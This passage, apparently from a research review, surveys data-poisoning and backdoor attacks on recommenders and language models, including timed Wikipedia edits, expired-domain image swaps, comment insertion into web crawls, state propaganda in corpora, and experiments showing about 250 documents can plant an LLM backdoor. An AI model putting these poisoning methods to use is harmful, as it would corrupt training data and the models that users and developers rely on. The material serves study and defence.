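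The tests used Amazon data on beauty products, with 22,363 users. The attacker added about 670 fake accounts, equal to 3% of the users, with 15 actions each. Real users averaged 6.5 actions, so the fake activity came to about 7% of the real activity. Against FPMC, a recommender that takes the order of purchases into account, the display rate reached 0.055, meaning that target items appeared in the top ten for an average of 5.5% of the 20 targeted users, or about one person. LOKI's display rates were on average more than eight times those of the best simple attack. The paper's abstract mentions two data sets and four recommenders, but the paper presents results for only one data set and two recommenders.

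LOKI outperformed the simple attacks by a wider margin against FPMC than against a recommender that ignores order. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker can exploit a sequential pattern only if the recommender can learn it, which resembles Carlini's finding that more accurate training methods were easier to poison. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning attacks suit hidden models but need a lot of data and can be unstable to train.

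An attacker who knows the recommender does not need a learned policy. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds items to the end of real users' histories, for example through malware on their computers. For each history, the program uses an influence function to estimate how adding each item in the catalogue would affect the target, adds the best one and repeats. With 12,000 items and five additions, this takes 60,000 estimates per user, instead of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ for all possible combinations. The result may not be the best combination, because the program never revises an earlier choice.

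### The dual-promotion attack

Most attacks of this kind train a surrogate recommender to rank the target item above all others, then use it to write the fake histories. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, identified two problems with this training. It lowers the ranking of items that users like, which makes recommendations noticeably worse. It also biases the surrogate so strongly towards the target that the surrogate repeats the target throughout the histories.

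Their attack, DDSP, uses a different attack loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\sum_u\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}\left(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{ut}\right)^2$$

Γ_u is the list of items the surrogate currently recommends to user u, ŷ_ui is its score for item i in that list, and ŷ_ut is its score for the target. If a recommended item scores 0.9 and the target 0.1, the squared difference is 0.64. The difference is zero when the scores are equal, so raising the target's score further would not reduce it.

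While the target scores lower than the other item, reducing the difference raises the target's score and lowers the other item's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as promoting both items at once, which isn't quite accurate. The surrogate also minimises the ordinary recommendation loss, which helps keep the other item's score up. A third term moves the target's embedding closer to those of the recommended items and away from the rest.

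The attacker first trains the surrogate on 10% of the real interactions. It then writes a set of fake histories, trains on the real and fake histories with all three losses, and writes a new set, until the losses stop improving. Each history starts with a random item. The surrogate proposes likely next items, and the program scores each possible extension s of the history by

$$r(s)=(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{average item score}+\lambda\cdot\text{average distance between items}$$

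The distance compares the items' embeddings, so λ controls how much variety matters. The program never uses an item twice in the same history.

Suppose the target is an obscure lip balm, λ is 0.5, and the random first item is shampoo, with a score of 0.6. The surrogate returns conditioner (0.9), a hair mask (0.8) and, because of the attack training, lip balm (0.7). All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity the scores stay fixed as the history grows.

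| Position | Candidate | Average score | Average distance | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Conditioner | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Second | Hair mask | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second | Lip balm | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Third | Conditioner | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Third | Sunscreen | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Lip balm wins the second position because it is so different from shampoo. Conditioner would have won if λ were zero. For the third position, the surrogate proposes conditioner again and sunscreen (0.7), and sunscreen wins. The history is now shampoo, lip balm, sunscreen.

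A recommender that trains on this history learns to predict lip balm after shampoo, and sunscreen after shampoo and lip balm. Other fake accounts start from other random items, so lip balm follows many different products. The better version of DDSP uses beam search, which extends several partial histories at once and keeps the best complete one. A search that kept two partial histories would also have kept shampoo and hair mask, in case that pair led to a better complete history.

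The experiments used three sets of Amazon customer data and two recommenders: SASRec, which had the same design as the surrogate, and CL4SRec, which did not. Fake accounts equalled 1% of the users and were as active as the average real user. For beauty products, that meant about 220 accounts with nine interactions each. The next table shows the percentage of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target item. The last column shows how often the top ten included the item the user actually chose next.

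| Data and recommender | No attack | Random items | Popular items | GAN | DDSP | Real next item, before → after DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 7.70 → 7.32 |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 2.67 | 3.17 | 7.56 → 7.33 |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.87 | 5.94 | 3.68 → 3.55 |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 3.69 → 3.64 |
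| Toys, SASRec | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 4.30 | 4.66 | 8.33 → 8.17 |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.06 | 4.32 | 8.27 → 8.00 |

On sports goods, SASRec recommended the attacker's item to more people than it correctly predicted purchases for. Each data set had only one target, an unpopular item, so the figures might differ for other products. The GAN in the table, an earlier attack that also generates fake histories, came close to DDSP on toys, and did better there when Zhao and colleagues counted the top 20 recommendations instead of the top ten. But on beauty products it cut CL4SRec's accuracy from 7.56% to 3.72%, which a shop would probably notice.

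Fake accounts with random items promoted nothing, yet they lowered SASRec's accuracy on beauty products to 7.30%, slightly further than DDSP did. The small losses of accuracy that DDSP causes are therefore not clearly due to promoting the target.

The new loss accounts for much of the attack's success. On beauty products with SASRec and no beam search, the squared-difference loss without the embedding term or the variety score put the target in 3.03% of top-ten lists. Adding the embedding term raised this to 3.34%, and adding the variety score raised it to 4.04%. On toys, the variety score made almost no difference to the top-ten rate.

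### Recommenders built on language models

Some recent recommenders put a user's history into a prompt and ask a language model for the next item. An attacker can then influence the result through an item's title as well as through fake accounts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, used a method called PUDA to attack such a system without knowing its prompt or parameters.

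The attacker first has to guess the recommender's prompt. The attacker gives GPT-4o example histories, each paired with the item that came next, and GPT-4o proposes prompts that might have produced those items. A program tests each prompt on a surrogate model, combines the two best, makes random changes to the good ones, and repeats the process until the best score stops rising. The surrogate is a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 20% of the real data and on altered histories that the attacker has submitted to the target recommender, which uses a three-billion-parameter model.

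GPT-4o also rewrites the target's title to resemble those of popular or frequently recommended items. The new title must stay close to the old one in meaning and share enough of its words, but the program doesn't check whether the new title is true. In one example, the new title of an eyebrow pencil kept the brand and colour but added a weight and a claim that the product was long-lasting.

The fake histories start with a popular item. At each step, the candidates are the surrogate's recommendations, the target items and the most popular tenth of the popular items. The program adds each candidate in turn to the history and calculates an embedding of the resulting text. It keeps the candidate that brings this embedding closest to the average for real histories:

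$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\text{similarity}\big(e(\text{history}+c),\,e_{\text{average}}\big)$$

This keeps the histories plausible, but the rule doesn't favour the target. After shampoo, it might well choose conditioner over the obscure lip balm, because many real customers buy shampoo and conditioner together. The target gets into a history only if it happens to make that history look typical.

The effect was tiny. Fake accounts equalled 2% of the users, or about 800 accounts for the beauty data. In that dataset, the rate at which the five target items appeared in the top ten rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from roughly 4 users in 40,000 to 16. The top-ten rate stayed at zero for Goodreads, a book review site. For Steam, a games shop, the top-50 rate rose from 0.084% to 0.164%.

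DDSP had a far larger effect with half the share of fake accounts, but this doesn't show that recommenders built on language models are safer. The two experiments used different recommenders, target items and versions of the beauty data, and PUDA's attacker had to guess the prompt. PUDA's selection rule may also partly explain the difference.

### Where simple poison works as well

The simple methods in the table did almost nothing to promote an unpopular item in an ordinary next-item recommender. Random histories contain the target item but give the recommender no consistent pattern to learn. Combining the target with popular items creates a pattern, but not one that fits what particular users like.

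PUDA's advantage is much less clear against recommenders built on language models. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation into the target's title, with no fake accounts, put the target in 0.0657% of top-50 lists, the same as PUDA. On beauty products, misspelling the target's title and adding random fake histories put it in 0.0318% of top-ten lists, compared with 0.0405% for PUDA.

A generator may also add little when the attacker controls the trigger. To test TrojanLM's sentence generator, Zhang and colleagues also inserted the trigger words into texts at random. These were the attack success rates on a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT:

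| Trigger and goal | Generated sentence | Words inserted at random |
|---|---|---|
| One noun, harmless text classed as toxic | 99.3% | 49.0% |
| One noun, toxic text classed as harmless | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| Noun and verb, harmless text classed as toxic | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| Noun and verb, toxic text classed as harmless | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Noun and adjective, harmless text classed as toxic | 94.5% | 82.3% |
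| Noun and adjective, toxic text classed as harmless | 97.3% | 97.8% |

With two trigger words, random insertion worked about as well as generated sentences in three of the four tests. The exception was the test that used a noun and an adjective meant to make harmless text look toxic. Random triggers also achieved most of BackTime's effect on most of its data sets. For question answering, however, generated sentences did clearly better, at 83% to 93% compared with about 70% for random insertion.

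Label flipping takes almost no computation. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues found that flipping 3% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.5 percentage points, while their generator lowered it by 2.8. Label flipping barely affected the convolutional network. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN if the victim used no filter, because pGAN sacrifices some of its effect to avoid detection.

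Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how the victim inspects the data. Inserting trigger words at random makes sentences ungrammatical, which simple checks can detect, but TrojanLM's generated sentences seemed to pass such checks. The evidence that fake shopping histories avoid detection is weaker. LOKI's test of stealth compared the lengths of histories before and after the attack, and DDSP's measured recommendation accuracy. None of the experiments with LOKI, DDSP or PUDA used a detector for fake accounts.

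An attacker also has less reason to build a specialised generator, because general-purpose language models can already write fluent text on any subject and have written some of the poison in the later attacks on pretraining.

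## How poisoned text reaches pretraining data, 2023 to 2026

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get it there without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. One works on collections of images and the other on Wikipedia.

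### Expired domains

Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. The captions stay in the published list, so an attacker can change the images but not the captions, which is the reverse of label flipping.

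Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten of these collections to find which had expired and were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker who started with the domains that cost least per image could control 0.01% of the collection, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05%. Older collections were generally more exposed, and the same sum would buy control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released in 2022, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domains had expired by then.

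The attack affects only people who download the images after the domains change hands. The researchers bought six expired domains from each collection to count these downloads, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model assigned the target image to the attacker's chosen class in 60% of trials.

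"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" (2023) describes an attack in which someone buys expired domains that a dataset links to and changes the content they serve. The paper found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. In one dataset, a single domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator who served advertisements.

A simple defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Six of the collections now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. The check also rejects images that a site has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million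 available images, most of them presumably harmless. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

The second attack matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages, so developers use snapshots, which are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently.

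When Carlini and colleagues studied the English snapshots, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. They could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Their estimates of past copying times were uncertain by another half hour, so an attacker could aim to time an edit to within an hour of the copying. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

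An edit fails if it comes after the copying, or so early that an editor reverts it first. If the attacker shifts every edit by a minutes from the predicted copying time, the share of edits that enter the snapshot is at least

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-r_i(a)\big)\,s_i(a)$$

D is the set of articles, rᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit to article i before the article is copied, and sᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes the edit in time and 0 if it is too late. Suppose the attacker edits one of three articles too late, and the edits to the other two have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of being reverted. Then A is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or 10%.

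With the best choice of a, the result for English Wikipedia was 6.5%. For 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The researchers calculated these figures from public edit histories, without editing Wikipedia themselves. They expect that bans and limits on editing speed would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of Wikipedia. An attacker might need far less, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents.

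Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them because editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about half of the vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

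Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of the training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT in 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker cannot know which pages the crawler will visit or which ones a developer will keep.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

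Anyone can add text to other people's pages by posting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of such comments, which is the chance that one ends up in a finished training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment is extracted})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

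Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. When they converted these copies to plain text with the program used for Dolma 3, 71.9% of the inserted comments remained.

The third probability is itself a product, because Dolma 3's pages pass through several filters. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses left 28.8% of the pages with comments. A language filter kept 40.4% of those as English, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 gives 5.5%. The full calculation is

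$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

That number overstates the work the attack would take. Only about 6,500 of 190,000 crawled pages have comments, and the attacker can skip the rest. Of the roughly 6,500 comments the attacker would post, about 4,600 would survive extraction and 250 would survive filtering. Finding places to post would take more work. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search more than four times as many pages.

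The paper points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of a finished corpus. Reaching the full 0.13% would also require posting a comment on every page that has comments, or about 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

Attackers can run the public filters on a draft before posting it, but this seems to help little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, and the rewritten comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the text around a comment probably matters more than the comment's wording. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with inserted comments.

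The estimate has several weaknesses. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues tested automatic posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common commenting platform. A real site may have spam protection that a saved page doesn't show, or a moderator who deletes the comment. The filtering rates come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The figure of 250 documents comes from work on a different kind of poison. Souly and colleagues paired a trigger with gibberish, whereas the inserted comments were fluent questions and answers. Graf and colleagues did find that such comments can shift a small model's preferences between brands if they reach its training data.

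### Advertisements and automatic rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that an attacker almost certainly cannot get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements that automated auctions place on other people's websites. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, and these advertisements appear only when the scripts run. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

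A crawler that runs a page's programs also captures little advertising text. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages this way, 75.9% of the advertising slots held the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text, but the text that the researchers inspected was Google's topic suggestions and stray program code, none of it written by advertisers. The researchers did not test sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly, which might be saved as ordinary text.

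Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by inserting four kinds into pages that had passed the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
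| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but their triggers seldom did. A program that tidies prose will probably delete or correct the rare strings that make good triggers, while fluent opinions survive much better.

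### Propaganda in Common Crawl

Governments publish large amounts of text that might influence language models. To prove that this text has influenced a model, a researcher has to show that a crawler saved it, a developer trained on it, and the training changed the model's answers. Much of the public evidence covers only the first step.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles, partly with the help of AI. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

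DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had trained on propaganda. It gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. It used a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages | Untested, because most of it postdates the model's training data |
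| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, from Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, linked to Glassbridge | Yes, with its text | Yes, almost word for word |

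The Glassbridge news pages failed for the same reason as the advertisements, which is that their text appears only when a browser runs the page's code. The Doppelgänger result shows that a model may not memorise text even when many pages of it have been saved. It doesn't prove that Meta filtered those pages out, because models cannot reproduce most of the text they are trained on. When a model does reproduce a text, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but it may have come from a copy on another site.

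DFRLab's evidence shows only that pages from the Pravda network were crawled. Its conclusion that training data has "already been compromised" rests on the RT article and the press release. Forty thousand pages is far more than 250, but the 250 figure applies to rare triggers, whereas the effect of articles about Ukraine also depends on everything else in the corpus about Ukraine.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched for 306 Pravda-related domains in Nemotron, a corpus that Nvidia had already filtered. The part labelled high quality contained 21,998 documents from these domains, or 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in the part labelled low quality. This suggests that quality filters can favour well-written propaganda, but the count probably includes many pages that aren't propaganda. In Common Crawl, Brandizzi's matches go back to 2013, and two-thirds are in Ukrainian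 or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the matched documents as outright propaganda. If the same share applied to Nemotron's high-quality part, it would contain about 590 such documents.

Developers can also remove propaganda that a crawler has saved. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data for a multilingual model. The developers added this filtering partly because of the Pravda network and partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, which leaves the remaining text one-sided.

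### State media in training sets and its effect on models

Several studies start with corpora that developers use. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched the filtered FineWeb corpora for the websites of state-owned or state-influenced media and found 118 million articles. In English, state media fell from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Within that share, outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93% based on 2025 ratings of editorial control applied to every year, or from 33% to 82% based on 2022 ratings. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters such as the BBC blocked crawlers, while the controlled outlets mostly stayed open.

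State media account for a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese ones. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, more than half of the state media pages came from controlled outlets.

Searching a corpus by website misses copies that appear on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched by text instead. They collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the government had scripted or had selected for an official app, and looked for long word sequences from them in CulturaX, an open training corpus. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders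 or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in place.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorisation. They chose 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, later replicated the test and found substantially higher rates for newer models.

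To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents. They then gave each version the same English post-training and compared its answers with those of the original model. When questioned in Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave the more favourable answer about China's government almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the extra documents had made no difference. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages.

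This is good evidence that the articles can change a model, but their effect is probably smaller in practice. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, and the articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining. In a commercial model's corpus, they would be scattered among many other Chinese documents.

The evidence about commercial models is indirect. On the study's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human judges found the Chinese answers more favourable to China than the English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. Both patterns could have other causes, since people writing in a country's own language might describe it more warmly even without state control. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive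 alone, but argue that influence through training data best explains the combined results.

They also think the influence has so far been unintentional. State newspapers write for human readers, and nobody placed their articles in the corpus to change a model, so the articles are not poison in the usual sense. But a government that wanted to influence models could get text into the corpus the same way.

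### Sabotage by critics of AI

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it considers a threat to humanity (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of poisoned data. According to an anonymous member, this data is program code with logical errors and other bugs, and the people behind the project work for large US AI companies.

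Landymore does not settle how many sites will take part or whether developers will be able to filter out the data easily. The project is meant to make models worse in general, which is harder than planting a backdoor. Its faulty code has to outweigh a huge amount of working code, and models have already learned to cope with the bugs in ordinary programs. Even if the poison did no damage, it might make data cleaning more expensive.

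Wilkowski (2026), in the Polish blog post *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models but doubts that such sabotage is resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, warns that a damaged model's mistakes would harm anyone who relied on it, whatever they thought of the company that built it.

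Landymore reports no measured effect on any model. An outsider would struggle to measure one, because commercial developers don't disclose their training data and there is no clean version of the same model for comparison.

Successes that people attribute to poisoned training data often involve web search instead. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and an incident in which misinformation groups got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page of invented facts about hot-dog-eating reporters and found chatbots repeating them less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for pretraining, so despite the essay's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live search. A company can fix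 such an error by blocking the page, without retraining the model.

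## How much poison a language model needs, 2024 to 2026

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison in a pretraining attack as a percentage of the corpus. This seems natural, because clean text should dilute the poison. It also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the number of label flips an attack needed grew at least roughly in proportion to the training set. If the same were true of pretraining, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take 5.9 billion tokens.

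### Four attacks with 0.1% of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. The poison was chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots but never in the format the trained models would later use. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, then preference training.

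They trained separate models for four attacks:

| Attack | Content of the poisoned chats | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The trigger, then random characters | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers to triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | A prompt and the trigger, then the same prompt repeated | Larger models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack, but the smallest leaked less |
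| Jailbreaking | A harmful request and the trigger, then a harmful answer | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | A question comparing two things, then an answer favouring the attacker's choice | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice, with no trigger needed |

When the trigger appeared, the jailbreaking attack often made the models produce repetitive, incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They dropped this explanation in the published version, where they report that the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training. Safety training would be a defence against this attack if it had removed the backdoor, but if the models never learned the behaviour, the attack might still work on a more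 capable model or with more poison.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the denial-of-service attack with less poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It was still clearly effective at 0.001% (one million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Because every model trained on the same amount of text, these results cannot separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the total amount of poison. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, and the experiments don't show whether an attacker would need that many or only one million.

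"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" treats 0.1% of the training data as within an attacker's reach. It multiplies Carlini and colleagues' estimate of the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, 6.5%, by Wikipedia's share of the corpus used for the first OLMo models, 4.3%, which gives almost 0.3%. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of Dolma 3, for which the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

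### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text changed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The training text ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

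The target behaviour was gibberish, as in the earlier denial-of-service attack. Each poisoned document started with a short extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is longer than expected from this recipe, probably because the random tokens came from a different tokenizer's vocabulary and the trained models' tokenizer split them into smaller pieces.

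To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue the openings of 300 texts it had not seen. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every size. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a summary with the training curves, from which the approximate figures in the last column come:

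| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of poison with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The share for the largest model is

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0000016=0.00016\%$$

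With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed against the 600-million-parameter model, even though those documents made up about 0.0014% of its corpus, almost nine times the rate at which 250 documents succeeded against the 13-billion-parameter model. This is hard to explain if the poison rate determines success.

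The results also rule out the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the clean text. If it did, the largest model would need almost 22 times as many as the smallest, or more than 2,000 even if the smallest needed only 100. But the results don't prove that the number is exactly constant. The tested levels of 100 and 250 documents are far enough apart that the number needed could have doubled between the smallest and largest models without changing which attacks succeeded.

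In the training curves, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after roughly 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. If anything, the larger models learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Training on 100 poisoned documents was not enough because it ended just before the larger models started to learn.

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may have compensated for the extra clean text. Additional runs help separate these effects because they kept the model size fixed and used half or twice the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues think that, over the full range of model sizes, clean text may weaken the attack slightly while larger models' greater learning ability makes up for it.

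The researchers did not vary the average length of the poisoned documents, so their experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Anthropic suggests that an attacker who could guarantee getting one web page into the training data could simply make the page longer. But the researchers did not test whether a single document of 420,000 tokens would work as well as 250 shorter ones.

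### Switching language, and spacing out the poison

A model can easily learn to produce gibberish, because any random text will do. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The model must still write coherent text, and the switch is easy to check. Each poisoned sequence was an ordinary English text with the trigger at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German.

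To avoid the cost of full pretraining, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had released copies saved throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its training and continued training it on poisoned data for 300 steps, varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% between runs. Models trained at different rates had similar attack success rates once they had seen the same number of poisoned sequences, though reaching that number took longer at lower rates.

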